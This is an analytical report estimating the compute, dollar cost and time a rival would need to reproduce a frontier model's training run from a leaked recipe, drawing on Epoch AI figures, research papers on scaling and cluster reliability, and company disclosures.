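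The table's figure of 1.3e27 FLOP for the biggest closed models of 2026 is a guess from an online forum. It assumes that a developer ran 200,000 H100s for three months at 40% of their peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic. DeepSeek-V3's chips reached only about 17 to 22% of their 8-bit peak. If each chip did useful work at the rate that DeepSeek and Meta achieved, the same cluster would complete about 5e26 FLOP in three months, the size of the reference run. Developers may have become better at 8-bit training since then, but no published run has shown the improvement that the guess requires.

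According to the Transformer article, Josh You, a data analyst at Epoch AI, did not expect a new pretraining run of 1e27 FLOP before 2027, and thought one would take at least 200,000 GPUs and probably more. But Epoch AI finds that the computation used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. On that trend, a run a year after Grok 4 would have taken 2.5e27 FLOP. Hours and costs rise in proportion to FLOP, so copying a model of 1.3e27 FLOP would take 2.6 times the hours and money of the reference run.

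### From computation to money

Denain and Wu convert FLOP into dollars in two steps. They divide the total by the useful work one chip does in an hour, which gives GPU-hours, and multiply by the price of renting the chip for an hour:

Cost = FLOP ÷ (peak speed × utilisation × 3,600) × price per GPU-hour

This estimate assumes a utilisation of 0.15 to 0.35 for pretraining and a price of $1.50 to $3.00 per GPU-hour. At a utilisation of 0.35, a chip with a peak of 989 trillion operations per second does about 1.25e18 useful FLOP in an hour, so 5e26 FLOP takes about 400 million GPU-hours.

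| Utilisation | GPU-hours for 5e26 FLOP | Cost at $1.50 per hour | Cost at $3.00 per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 936 million | $1.4 billion | $2.8 billion |
| 0.35 | 401 million | $0.6 billion | $1.2 billion |
| 0.50 | 281 million | $0.4 billion | $0.8 billion |

Denain and Wu chose a lower range than Epoch AI's usual 0.30 to 0.50 because the companies they studied, the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai, use H800s. Epoch AI's range better fits a rival with H100s, although Llama 3.1's 35% is near the bottom of it. The hours in the table are for H100s or H800s. A Vera Rubin GPU has about four times the peak speed, so it would need roughly a quarter as many hours, but each hour costs more.

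Denain and Wu treat the ends of their ranges as the 10th and 90th percentiles, so each input has a one-in-five chance of falling outside its range. Utilisation and price are also unlikely to both be at their worst. Combining the two distributions gives a middle estimate of about $1.3 billion for the reference run, with an 80% chance that the cost lies between $0.75 billion and $2.25 billion. These figures assume the run took 5e26 FLOP. If it took 1e26, the middle estimate would be about $0.26 billion, and if it took 1e27, about $2.6 billion.

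Prices from other sources fall inside the range. DeepSeek assumed $2 per GPU-hour when it calculated that DeepSeek-V3 cost $5.6 million, excluding earlier research and experiments. Hyperstack charged the same rate for H100s in July 2026. The reference run uses about 150 times as many FLOP as DeepSeek-V3, so scaling up DeepSeek's figure gives roughly $850 million.

For older models, the formula gives results close to published costs. RAND cited a training cost of $78 million for GPT-4. Divided by the 57 million GPU-hours in the leaked data, that is about $1.40 an hour, a little below Denain and Wu's range but for an older and slower chip. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Epoch AI's central estimate of 3.4e25 FLOP gives $41 million to $82 million at a utilisation of 0.35, in line with the few tens of millions that Anthropic mentioned. The Claude comparison is not an independent test, because Epoch AI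 used Anthropic's comments to estimate the FLOP.

The rental price covers the chips and the data centre around them. The rival also has to pay for engineers, data and any failed attempts. A rival that buys its chips needs far more money up front, but still has them after the run.

### Why reinforcement learning raises the cost

In pretraining, the text already exists, so the chips can process thousands of tokens at once. In reinforcement learning, the model first has to write its own answers one token at a time, because each token depends on the ones before it. For every new token, the chips have to read the weights and the stored record of the earlier text from memory, but they do little arithmetic with this data, so they spend much of their time waiting for memory, even when they work on many answers together.

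Reinforcement learning also has to coordinate two jobs, writing answers and adjusting the weights. If the same chips switch between the jobs, or one group of chips has to wait for the other, some of them sit idle. *GLM-5* describes software that separates the two jobs so that both groups of chips can keep working, and reports a large gain in efficiency.

Reinforcement learning also takes more FLOP per token than pretraining. Generating a token takes one forward pass, or two FLOP per active parameter, and training on it takes another six. Because pretraining takes only those six, reinforcement learning would match its computation with three quarters as many tokens. For DeepSeek-V4-Pro, that would be about 25 trillion generated tokens. Some methods add more passes. DeepSeek trained separate specialist models for areas such as mathematics and coding, then trained a single model to imitate them,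 so the specialists also had to process the text it trained on.

How far reinforcement learning lowers utilisation is uncertain. Denain and Wu give a range of 0.05 to 0.20 in the body of their article and 0.01 to 0.10 in its appendix, and both are assumptions rather than measurements. Suppose that the reference run still took 5e26 FLOP in all, with pretraining at a utilisation of 0.35. The total number of GPU-hours would then depend on how much of the run was reinforcement learning and how efficiently it ran:

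| Utilisation in reinforcement learning | GPU-hours if it is 20% of the FLOP | GPU-hours if it is 50% of the FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 460 million | 550 million |
| 0.10 | 600 million | 900 million |
| 0.05 | 880 million | 1.6 billion |

If reinforcement learning used half of the FLOP at a utilisation of 0.10, the run would cost $1.4 billion to $2.7 billion, more than twice as much as a run with pretraining alone. At a utilisation of 0.01, the bottom of the range in the appendix, a 20% share of the FLOP for reinforcement learning would push the total above 3 billion GPU-hours and the cost to at least $4.7 billion. Utilisation in reinforcement learning is therefore one of the largest uncertainties in the estimate, and a rival whose recipe covered only pretraining would have to find it out for itself.

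Post-training's share of the final run has grown quickly. It was a negligible part of DeepSeek-V3's run at the end of 2024. Transformer reported in 2025 that post-training was coming to cost about as much as pretraining, and that Epoch AI's researchers did not think it could keep growing at that rate for much more than a year. If the two stages are now about equal for leading models, the right-hand column is the better guide to the reference run, and a formula that counts only pretraining tokens would miss half of the FLOP and well over half of the cost.

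## How much of the original developer's work does a known recipe save?

Most of a developer's research compute, meaning all the computation used to develop models, including experiments, failed runs, synthetic data and final training runs, goes to finding out what to train. At three companies with available estimates, final runs accounted for 10% to 23% of spending on research compute. A rival whose recipe made every experiment unnecessary would therefore spend about a tenth to a quarter as much as the original developer. In practice, a rival has to repeat some of the work, so a fifth to a half is more realistic.

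### What companies spend on final runs

Before a final run, a developer trains many small models to compare designs, generates synthetic data, and checks whether promising ideas still work at larger sizes. It also trains models it never releases. Companies seldom publish what this work costs. Epoch AI estimated what OpenAI spent on it in 2024. In March 2026 Denain and Wu added MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese developers that had disclosed their research compute spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange.

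| Company | Period | Research compute spending | Share spent on final runs | Final runs in dollars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | $480 million |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | $32 million |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | $27 million |

The OpenAI total comes from press reports about documents the company showed investors in September 2024, so it includes projections for the last months of the year. OpenAI put its training compute at $3 billion. It also recorded $1 billion for research compute, which was one year's portion of a cost spread over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed two years, which makes the research spending $2 billion and the total $5 billion. If OpenAI had spread the cost over three years, the total would be $6 billion and final runs would account for 8% of it.

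GPT-4.5 accounts for most of the $480 million. Epoch AI assumed that OpenAI trained it on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3.00 per GPU-hour. The middle of those ranges gives about $390 million.

For the Chinese companies, Denain and Wu estimated the FLOP of each released model and converted them to dollars. They counted models released up to one quarter after the spending period, because companies pay for development some months before release. They ran a simulation 50,000 times, each time drawing new values for utilisation, price and, where a developer had disclosed too little, the FLOP total.

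The ranges are wide. MiniMax's share depends heavily on one model, Hailuo 02, whose final training run could have cost anywhere from $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo family, the share falls to 12.2%, with a 90% range of 6.4% to 23.5%. This figure is somewhat too low because the total still includes research spending on Hailuo. Z.ai's share is probably too high because its disclosed spending covers only fees to outside computing companies, not the hardware it owns.

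The shares also measure spending, and final runs get more useful FLOP per dollar because chips used for experiments sit idle between jobs or run jobs that fail. If Z.ai's research chips did half as much useful arithmetic per dollar as the chips in its final runs, those runs would account for 22% of its useful FLOP instead of 12.3%.

Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. An estimated $5.93 billion or more of that went to training, research and the company's own use of its models. The filing does not separate final training runs from the rest, so these newer figures don't settle the split between them.

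### What a complete recipe would save

If a recipe gave a rival everything the original developer had learned from its experiments, the rival would need only the final run, which would cost 9.6% to 22.6% of what the developer spent on research compute. The middle cost estimate for the reference run of 5e26 FLOP is $1.3 billion. At those shares, the developer would have spent roughly $6 billion to $14 billion on research compute, and the recipe would save the rival between $4 billion and $12 billion. That fits the claim by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues that a leak could erase an advantage that took years and billions of dollars to build.

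This calculation slightly overstates how much a known recipe saves, because a company's research compute also goes to other projects and future models. If a developer used 30% of its research compute on its next generation of models, at most 70% would have gone to the current one, and the rival would save less.

Denain and Wu looked for signs that companies save money by learning from others. If they do, companies behind the frontier should need fewer experiments and spend a larger share of their budgets on final runs. MiniMax, which distilled from Anthropic's models on a large scale, fits this prediction if Hailuo is included. Z.ai does not, because its share is close to OpenAI's. Neither company is known to have had a complete recipe for a rival's model, so this is weak evidence about how much one would save. But both could read published research and query the leading models, and both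 still spent more than three quarters of their research compute on work other than final runs.

### What DeepSeek's $5.6 million covers

Many people took the cost DeepSeek published for DeepSeek-V3 to be the cost of developing it. In late January 2025, Nvidia and Broadcom lost a combined $800 billion in market value in one day as investors reacted to DeepSeek's sudden popularity, according to NBC New York.

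DeepSeek had said that the figure covered only the rental cost of the final run, nearly all of it for pretraining, and excluded "prior research and ablation experiments on architectures, algorithms, or data". The figure also leaves out whatever DeepSeek spent on the R1 models whose outputs it used in post-training.

Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) gave much larger estimates in *DeepSeek Debates*, an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis. They put DeepSeek's investment in GPUs at more than $500 million, its total spending on servers at about $1.6 billion, and the cost of operating them at $944 million. They believed it had access to around 50,000 Nvidia GPUs of the H100's generation, about 10,000 of them H800s. The article gives little of the evidence behind these estimates.

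The two sets of figures are consistent. The $1.6 billion would buy a fleet that DeepSeek shares with High-Flyer, the hedge fund it grew out of. The two companies use it for trading, serving customers and research as well as training. DeepSeek-V3's final run used 2,048 chips, about 4% of that fleet, for two months. Buying hardware costs far more than the value one run uses up. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) estimates that the hardware used to train GPT-4 cost $800 million to buy, while the run used up about $40 million in hardware value and energy.

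Neither figure shows what it cost to develop DeepSeek-V3. If DeepSeek divided its spending as the other three companies did, a final run of $5.6 million would mean it spent $25 million to $58 million on research compute. A rival that had DeepSeek's data and working code, and could rent the chips, would pay about $5.6 million to repeat the final run.

### What it took to find the ideas in a recipe

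In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) listed 36 pretraining innovations used in Llama 3 or DeepSeek-V3. For each one, he added up the FLOP of every model trained for the paper that introduced it, including the ablation studies, and recorded the speed of the hardware where he could.

| Innovation | Year | FLOP in the published experiments | As a share of DeepSeek-V3's final run |
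|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 2017 | 4.0e19 | 0.001% |
| Chinchilla scaling laws (how to balance model size and data) | 2022 | 1.05e23 | 3% |
| FP8-LM (training in 8-bit arithmetic) | 2023 | 1.08e23 | 3% |
| DeepSeekMoE (DeepSeek's mixture-of-experts design) | 2024 | 1.19e23 | 4% |
| Multi-head latent attention (a compressed record of earlier text) | 2024 | 1.56e23 | 5% |
| Multi-token prediction (predicting several tokens ahead) | 2024 | 3.85e23 | 12% |
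| DeepSeek's method for balancing experts | 2024 | 2.8e21 | 0.1% |

Nine of the 36 took a negligible number of FLOP. Most of those nine spread work across many chips without changing the mathematical result, so their inventors could test them with a few training steps. For the other 27, the FLOP used grew about 2.5-fold a year.

The published experiments behind all 36 used about 1.5e24 FLOP in total, 0.3% of the reference run. The experiments behind the 17 that DeepSeek-V3 uses took about 1.1e24 FLOP, a third as much as its final run, and DeepSeek itself developed only five of the 17. Yet the estimated shares for OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai imply that a company spends three to nine times as much on other research compute as on final runs.

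Some of the difference arises because Barnett counted only experiments reported in papers, which leaves out failed ideas, preliminary tests, and later studies that checked an innovation at a larger size. He also excluded post-training and the private work of companies such as OpenAI. In addition, the comparison mixes FLOP with money, and experiments get fewer FLOP per dollar. Still, a gap of ten times or more suggests that the successful experiments are a small part of the total. If so, a recipe is valuable mainly because a rival can learn from it which ideas worked and avoid paying to test the others.

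Barnett studied whether limits on computing power would slow progress in algorithms. He found that a cap of eight H100s, or of the FLOP used to train OpenAI's GPT-2 in 2019, would have ruled out only about half of the innovations. He concluded that US export controls on chips were unlikely to stop rival states from developing new algorithms. If he is right, a rival with modest hardware could discover parts of a recipe on its own, and a leaked recipe would mostly save it time. If the computation used for innovations keeps growing on its current trend, the median innovation that uses a meaningful amount of computation will take 1e24 FLOP by 2028, or about 800,000 hours of H100 time at 35% utilisation.

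### What the rival still has to pay for

A recipe removes the need to choose between designs, but the rival still has to check that its own version of the chosen design works. DeepSeek's use of other people's ideas gives some indication of how much compute this takes. OpenAI researchers used 6.6e22 FLOP to develop fill-in-the-middle, which trains a model to fill a gap in a text. According to Barnett, DeepSeek then used 8.6e22 FLOP to validate it. DeepSeek's experiments on multi-token prediction took 1.7e23 FLOP, a little under half of what the original paper's experiments took. Each of these checks took only 3% to 5% of the FLOP in DeepSeek-V3's final run.

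Tests at larger scale cost more. OpenAI prepares for a final run with test runs known as derisking runs, which Epoch AI counted as research. A rival that knows the design has already worked can do fewer of these, but a fault in its own software may appear only when many chips work together. In 2021, Narayanan and colleagues developed one of the methods on Barnett's list, which divides a model across chips. Developing it took almost no FLOP, but they tested it on hardware as fast as about 480 H100s. Anyone who rewrites such software needs a similar cluster to debug it. Interconnects' *DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models* estimates that only three to five other laboratories had optimised their software as well as DeepSeek.

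Delays are expensive once the rival has its full cluster. If the reference run costs $1.3 billion and lasts 100 days, each day the chips sit idle during a repair costs $13 million. Abandoning a run a quarter of the way through adds more than $300 million.

The rival may also have to rebuild the data. If it needs a trillion tokens of synthetic text from a model the size of DeepSeek-V3, generating them would take about 7.4e22 FLOP, 2% of the compute used to train that model. But generating text keeps chips much less busy than pretraining does. At 5% utilisation it would take 416,000 GPU-hours, 15% as many as DeepSeek's final training run, and at 20% utilisation it would take 4% as many. Neither figure includes filtering the text or paying for data that the rival can't generate.

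Two older projects show what these costs can add up to. Meta built OPT-175B in 2022 as a replication of OpenAI's GPT-3, and its developers put the total cost at roughly twice that of the largest run. BLOOM, an open model of similar size that an international group of researchers trained in the same year, used only 37% of its project's energy in the final run, according to figures that Cottier and colleagues cite, so the whole project used about 2.7 times as much as that run. Combining these ratios with the shares for the three companies gives the rival's research compute as a percentage of the original developer's:

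| Rival's total compute spending | If final runs were 9.6% of the original's | If 12.3% | If 22.6% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final run only | 10% | 12% | 23% |
| 1.5 times the final run | 14% | 18% | 34% |
| Twice the final run, as for OPT-175B | 19% | 25% | 45% |
| 2.7 times the final run, as for BLOOM | 26% | 33% | 61% |

OPT-175B is the better guide, since Meta was trying to reproduce a model whose design OpenAI had described. At that ratio, a copy of the reference run would cost about $2.6 billion in compute. This may be too high, because OPT's largest run cost only about $2 million, and debugging may not grow in proportion to the size of the run. A rival that stole the training code as well as the documents could also do better than Meta did. But the estimate could be too low because post-training was a much smaller part of the work in 2022 than it is now.

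### Staff, energy and time

In 2024, Cottier and colleagues published the most detailed breakdown of development costs, covering GPT-3, OPT-175B, GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra. Chips and other hardware made up 47% to 64% of the total, research and engineering staff 29% to 49%, and energy 2% to 6%. Excluding employees' equity, staff made up 19% to 33%. The researchers had to guess what fraction of their time the people listed on each paper had spent on the model.

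They also assumed that total compute was 1.2 to 4 times that of the final run, with a median of 2.2, based on evidence from GPT-3, OPT-175B, BLOOM and Meta's data centres. The estimates for OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai imply 4 to 10 times. Part of the increase may be real, since companies now run many more experiments, but the newer figures also cover all of a company's research in a year, not just the work on one model.

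A recipe would save the rival some of the staff cost, but less than it saves in compute, because the rival still needs engineers to build and run the training system. The staff saving matters less at the scale of the reference run than it did in 2024. The GPT-4 report listed 284 contributors. Employing that many people full-time for a year would cost $94 million at the median pay Cottier and colleagues assumed, $330,000 a year. That is 7% of the $1.3 billion cost of the final run.

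The months of work are harder to price. At the rates DeepSeek achieved in its final run, the published experiments for multi-head latent attention would have taken about 130,000 GPU-hours, or about $260,000. But Patel and colleagues say a whole team spent several months developing the technique. A rival with the finished design can skip those months and start writing the training software at once.

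## How long does the run take, and what limits how short it can be?

On 200,000 H100s, the reference run of 5e26 FLOP would take about 84 days at a utilisation of 0.35. Getting from the first pretraining step to a usable model would take longer, roughly 100 to 190 days, because reinforcement learning uses the chips less fully and post-training involves work that more hardware does not speed up. A larger cluster would finish sooner, but each extra chip would help less than the last, because training steps must run one after another and bigger clusters break down more often.

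### From FLOP to days

The formula that estimates FLOP from chips and time can be rearranged to give the duration:

Duration = FLOP ÷ (chips × peak speed × utilisation)

At a utilisation of 0.35, an H100 does about 346 trillion useful operations per second, so 100,000 of them do 3.46e19. A run of 5e26 operations would take them 14.4 million seconds, or 167 days. The table shows the run time in days for other clusters and for the range of utilisation used earlier for costs.

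| H100s | Utilisation 0.15 | Utilisation 0.35 | Utilisation 0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 1,950 | 836 | 585 |
| 50,000 | 780 | 334 | 234 |
| 100,000 | 390 | 167 | 117 |
| 200,000 | 195 | 84 | 59 |
| 400,000 | 98 | 42 | 29 |

The reference run would take about 22 years on 2,048 chips, the number DeepSeek used for DeepSeek-V3. Reinforcement learning would lengthen all of these times. If it accounted for half of the FLOP and ran at a utilisation of 0.10, the run would take 188 days instead of 84 on 200,000 chips.

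### How long published runs took

The table below shows some of the language models from Epoch AI's list of more than a hundred training run lengths. It also includes DeepSeek-V3, whose 57 days are calculated from its GPU-hours and chip count, and an unnamed model from ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that the ByteDance model took three months on 9,600 GPUs. The last column gives the number of H100s that would do the same work in the same time at a utilisation of 0.35.

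| Model | Year | FLOP | Days | H100s for the same speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 3.1e23 | 15 | 700 |
| PaLM (Google) | 2022 | 2.5e24 | 64 | 1,300 |
| BLOOM | 2022 | 3.7e23 | 117 | 100 |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | 2.1e25 | 95 | 7,400 |
| Falcon-180B | 2023 | 3.8e24 | 180 | 700 |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | 2023 | 5.0e25 | 100 | 17,000 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2024 | 3.8e25 | 89 | 14,000 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2024 | 3.3e24 | 57 | 1,900 |
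| Grok 3 | 2025 | 4.6e26 | 90 | 171,000 |
| EXAONE 4.0 (LG) | 2025 | 2.7e24 | 133 | 700 |
| ByteDance's model | 2025 | Unknown | About 90 | Unknown |

Epoch AI's list of durations uses 3.5e26 FLOP for Grok 3, lower than its other estimate of 4.6e26. Using the lower figure would reduce the last column to 130,000.

Papers often say Llama 3.1 405B took 54 days to train, and the ByteDance paper is one of them. *LLM-PRISM* (2026), a paper on faulty GPUs, describes those 54 days as a snapshot of pretraining, and the GPU-hours support this. Meta's run took 30.84 million GPU-hours, which is 78 days on its 16,384 chips. Epoch AI's figure is 89 days, so a rival that planned on 54 would be five weeks short. The eleven days beyond 78 could be interruptions or periods when part of the cluster was doing something else.

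The number of chips has affected training duration much more than model size has. Falcon-180B, from the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, took twice as long to train as Grok 3 despite using less than a hundredth of the computation. Between GPT-4 and Grok 3, computation grew about 22-fold while the duration stayed at around three months, so nearly all of the increase came from more and faster chips.

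Epoch AI finds that frontier runs have lengthened about 1.4-fold a year since 2020 (90% confidence interval 1.3 to 1.5), based on 38 models that were among the five largest when they were published. If run length had grown at that rate from GPT-4's 95 days, Grok 3 would have taken about 180 days, twice as long as it did. A few models can't refute a trend fitted to 38, but they give little reason to expect that runs on the scale of Grok 4 must take half a year.

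### Why developers don't train for years

Epoch AI expects runs to stop lengthening at around nine months. *The longest training run* (Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2022) makes the argument by considering a developer with a fixed budget and a deadline. Starting early gives the developer more time to train, but waiting lets it buy better chips with the same money.

Suppose that the computation a dollar buys grows at a continuous rate of g per year. A run that starts L years before the deadline uses chips that are worse than the newest ones by a factor of e^(−gL), so the total computation is proportional to:

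L × e^(−gL)

This is largest when L = 1/g. If the run is shorter than that, the developer would gain more training time by lengthening it than it would lose by using older chips, and the reverse is true for a longer run.

Better algorithms act like better chips, since they get a better model out of the same arithmetic. Epoch AI estimates that algorithms improve threefold a year and hardware 1.35-fold. Continuous rates are the natural logarithms of these factors, and they add:

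L = 1 ÷ (ln 3 + ln 1.35) = 1 ÷ (1.10 + 0.30) = 0.715 years, or 8.6 months

The 90% confidence interval for the limit on run length is 6.1 to 14.2 months, mostly because the rate of algorithmic progress is uncertain. If the trend in run lengths continues, frontier runs would reach the limit in May 2027, with an interval of August 2025 to September 2029.

The limit depends heavily on what the developer expects to improve. In the 2022 version, which assumed slower progress, Sevilla and colleagues got 3.6 years if only hardware improves and 6.5 months if hardware, algorithms and budgets all do. In May 2026 they added a case in which the developer also buys new chips during the run, and got a limit of 10.2 months.

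Moderate changes in the run's length around the optimum also make little difference. If a developer's deadline is a year away, starting at once gives it the equivalent of 12 months of training with today's chips and algorithms. Waiting 3.4 months and training for the remaining 8.6 gives the best result, equivalent to 12.8 months, while waiting six months gives 12.1. Only a much shorter run loses a lot. Training for just the last three months gives the equivalent of 8.6 months, about a third less than the best choice.

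Developers do not appear to choose the length of their runs this way. New chips arrive every year or two, so waiting a few weeks usually doesn't get a developer better ones. The calculation also treats chips as bought for one run only, although companies reuse them for the next model, and it leaves out the customers a company loses by releasing late.

Sevilla and colleagues reply that the limit can hold even if nobody calculates it, because many companies start runs at different times, and in any given quarter the largest model will come from the company whose run was closest to the optimal length. Epoch AI also doubts that allowing for sudden jumps in hardware and algorithms would change the result much.

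This reply is a reasonable argument for a ceiling on run length. The longest language-model run on Epoch AI's list is Falcon-180B's, at 180 days, and the few longer runs trained systems to play games. But the reply doesn't explain why the largest runs have taken about three months, well below the supposed optimum. Sevilla and colleagues also don't expect their model to apply to a company that rents a small share of the available chips. Such a company should wait until close to its deadline and then train briefly on a very large number of GPUs.

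### Why the nine-month limit does not apply to a rival with a recipe

The developer in this argument wants as much computation as possible by a fixed date, whereas a rival with a recipe already knows how much computation it needs and wants to finish as early as possible. Waiting for better algorithms would not help the rival as long as it followed the recipe, because the recipe fixes the algorithms.

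Better chips could still be worth waiting for. If the run would take D years on the chips that the rival can afford today, and the rival waits w years before spending the same money on newer ones, it finishes after this many years:

w + D × e^(−0.30w)

Waiting for better chips makes a run finish sooner only if D, the time the run would take if started now, is more than 1 ÷ 0.30, or about 3.3 years. The reference run would take that long on about 14,000 H100s. A rival that can afford only 5,000 H100s would need 9.2 years if it started now, but could finish 6.7 years from now by waiting 3.4 years for better chips. Any rival that can afford more than about 14,000 should start as soon as it has them.

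A rival with 50,000 H100s would therefore train for 334 days, well past Epoch AI's limit, and would have no reason to stop or delay. By then the original developer might be selling something better, which would make the copy less valuable but wouldn't change how soon the rival could have it.

### Why more chips stop helping

A rival with enough money could instead try to finish in days, but the steps of training have to run one after another. The software divides the training text into batches. In each step, the chips split up one batch, calculate how each weight should change, then combine their results and update the weights once. The next step starts from the new weights, so it can't begin until the current one has finished.

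Large runs take hundreds of thousands of these steps. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports that a normal step took about 20 seconds on average in tests at Meta. At 20 seconds a step, Grok 3's 90-day run would have taken about 390,000 steps, and the reference run on 100,000 H100s would take about 720,000. The real numbers could be several times higher or lower, because step length depends on the model, the batch and the cluster.

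One way to finish sooner is to use larger batches, and so fewer steps. Each batch gives an estimate of how the weights should change, and a larger batch gives a more accurate one, much as a larger opinion poll does. While the estimates are still noisy, doubling the batch nearly halves the number of steps. Once they are accurate, more text in the same step adds little. Engineers call the point between these two situations the critical batch size. In a simple model of the effect:

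Steps = minimum steps × (1 + critical batch size ÷ batch size)

At the critical batch size, training takes twice the minimum number of steps. If a rival used a batch ten times larger on ten times as many chips, each step would take as long as before, and the number of steps would fall to 1.1 times the minimum. The run would finish in 55% of the time but use 5.5 times as many GPU-hours. For the reference run, that would raise the middle cost estimate from $1.3 billion to about $7 billion.

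The critical batch size depends on the model and the data, and it tends to rise during training, so a rival can't look it up. But a full recipe gives the batch size the developer used. If the developer was in a hurry, it probably chose one about as large as it could use efficiently, which would leave the rival little room to speed up training with a larger one. A rival that changed the batch size would also have to find new values for other settings, such as how far the weights move in each step.

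The alternative is to keep the batch the same size and divide it among more chips, so that each step takes less time. At two seconds a step, 390,000 steps would take nine days. But each chip would then have a tenth of the work, while messages between chips would take about as long as before, so the chips would spend a larger share of each step waiting.

Distance makes this worse. A cluster of more than 100,000 GPUs inevitably spans several buildings, according to Salpekar and colleagues. On Meta's network, messages between racks take 7 times as long to arrive as messages within a rack, and messages between buildings take 30 times as long. Meta limits the delay by dividing the cluster into groups of thousands of GPUs. Each group is in one place and trains on a different part of the batch, so the groups only have to combine their results once per step.

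Pretraining also has stages that a rival can't run side by side, because each continues from the weights that the previous one produced. Wan and colleagues describe a typical sequence that starts with a small run to check the algorithms, followed by the main run on a broad mix of text. Developers then shift the mix towards areas such as mathematics and code, move on to longer texts, and sometimes finish with a short stage on selected data.

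### Failures grow with the cluster

When all the chips work in step, one failure stops the whole cluster. The software then has to replace the faulty machine, reconnect the chips and reload the last checkpoint, a saved copy of the state of training. Salpekar and colleagues estimate that a cluster of 100,000 GPUs has a failure every 18 minutes and takes up to 10 minutes to recover, even after much work on shortening restarts. That can leave as little as 8 minutes of every 18 for training, or 44% of the time.

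Another Meta job, on about 32,000 GPUs, was training 95 to 97% of the time. At these rates, 100,000 chips do the work of 44,000 that never fail, and 32,000 do the work of about 31,000, so three times as much hardware would finish a run only about 1.4 times as fast. If the utilisation of 0.35 applies only while the chips are training, the reference run on 100,000 H100s would take 380 days instead of 167.

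The estimate of a failure every 18 minutes may be too pessimistic. The 32,000-GPU job had 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day. At that rate, assuming eight GPUs per server, a 100,000-GPU run would be interrupted every 50 minutes and would spend 80% of its time training. Wan and colleagues cite a higher rate for Meta's Llama 3, one hardware failure every 2.78 hours on 16,000 GPUs. At 100,000 GPUs, that rate would mean a failure every 27 minutes, leaving 63% of the time for training.

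Better software recovers much of the lost time. Meta's new method restarts only the group that contains the failed machine, while the other groups keep training. On 98,000 GPUs, this cut the pause after a failure from 10 minutes to 3, and Salpekar and colleagues estimate that the cluster would spend 80% of its time training. At that rate, the reference run would take about 209 days on 100,000 chips. Their evidence that the method doesn't harm the model is weaker, because they extrapolated from experiments on 256 GPUs.

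Results for clusters of up to 600,000 GPUs come only from simulations. *SPARe* (Lee, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving several groups of chips the same data, so that others can cover for a group that fails. The method cuts training time by 40 to 50% compared with older ways of duplicating work, but the chips still do two to three times as much arithmetic as they would without duplication. At best, then, 600,000 chips would do the useful work of 200,000 to 300,000.

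A damaged chip can also return wrong numbers without stopping the cluster or giving an error message, which engineers call silent data corruption. *LLM-PRISM* reports that Meta blamed it for six unplanned interruptions in the 54-day Llama snapshot, and that Google estimated one such event every week or two while training Gemini. On Meta's 32,000-GPU job, engineers traced 37 interruptions of this kind and other numerical errors to seven machines, and each investigation took from several hours to several days. In one case, 32 neighbouring parameters out of 2 trillion suddenly jumped to enormous values.

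Long runs can go smoothly at a smaller scale. ByteDance's three-month job on 9,600 GPUs was training 97% of the time. By comparison, Sevilla and colleagues note that in 2022 Meta could not keep OPT-175B training for more than a day or two at a time on 128 machines.

Many of ByteDance's interruptions were deliberate. In one ten-day stretch on 1,000 GPUs, it restarted a run 27 times, partly because engineers were still changing the training method and speeding up the code. Across all its language-model jobs over three months, 17% of incidents were manual restarts of this kind. A rival that had stolen the finished code could avoid some of these restarts, while one working only from a description would probably need more.

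### What comes after pretraining

Post-training starts from the finished pretrained weights, so a rival can't complete it until pretraining ends. While pretraining runs, the rival can prepare examples, tasks and scoring programs, and can rehearse on partly trained weights.

Elon Musk's statements about his company's models in 2026 give some idea of how long an experienced developer takes to get from the end of pretraining to release. xAI, now called SpaceXAI, had finished pretraining a 1.5-trillion-parameter model by May, when Musk said that fine-tuning and reinforcement learning were under way, according to *马斯克：Grok 4.6训练进入最后阶段，2万亿参数模型下周完成初步训练* (2026), a report on the Chinese technology news site IT之家. The company released the model as Grok 4.5 on 8 July, as CNA's *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5 model for coding, agentic tasks* reports. If pretraining ended in May, the release came five to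 ten weeks later.

On 18 July, Musk said that a model with 2 trillion parameters would finish pretraining the following week. This was probably Grok 4.7, which he later said had 2.1 trillion parameters, according to Qazinform's *Musk sets August target for Grok 4.6 launch*. SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok 4.7* (2026) confirms that the model has a new, larger base and went through a longer reinforcement learning run than Grok 4.6. It came out on 21 September, eight to nine weeks after Musk had forecast pretraining would end. No public source confirms that pretraining finished on time, and if it ran late, the time between its end and the release was shorter.

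The schedule was hard to predict even near the end. Musk expected to release Grok 4.7 in about ten days, around 12 September, according to The Standard's *SpaceXAI to launch Grok 4.7 model in 10 days to outpace rivals*, but the launch came nine days late.

A developer can also keep improving a model after its first release. Grok 4.6 came out on 12 August, five weeks after Grok 4.5, with the same number of parameters. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that engineers had trained the earlier model for longer on AI-generated data, then on sample prompts and responses, and finally with reinforcement learning. The time a rival needs therefore depends partly on which version it wants to match.

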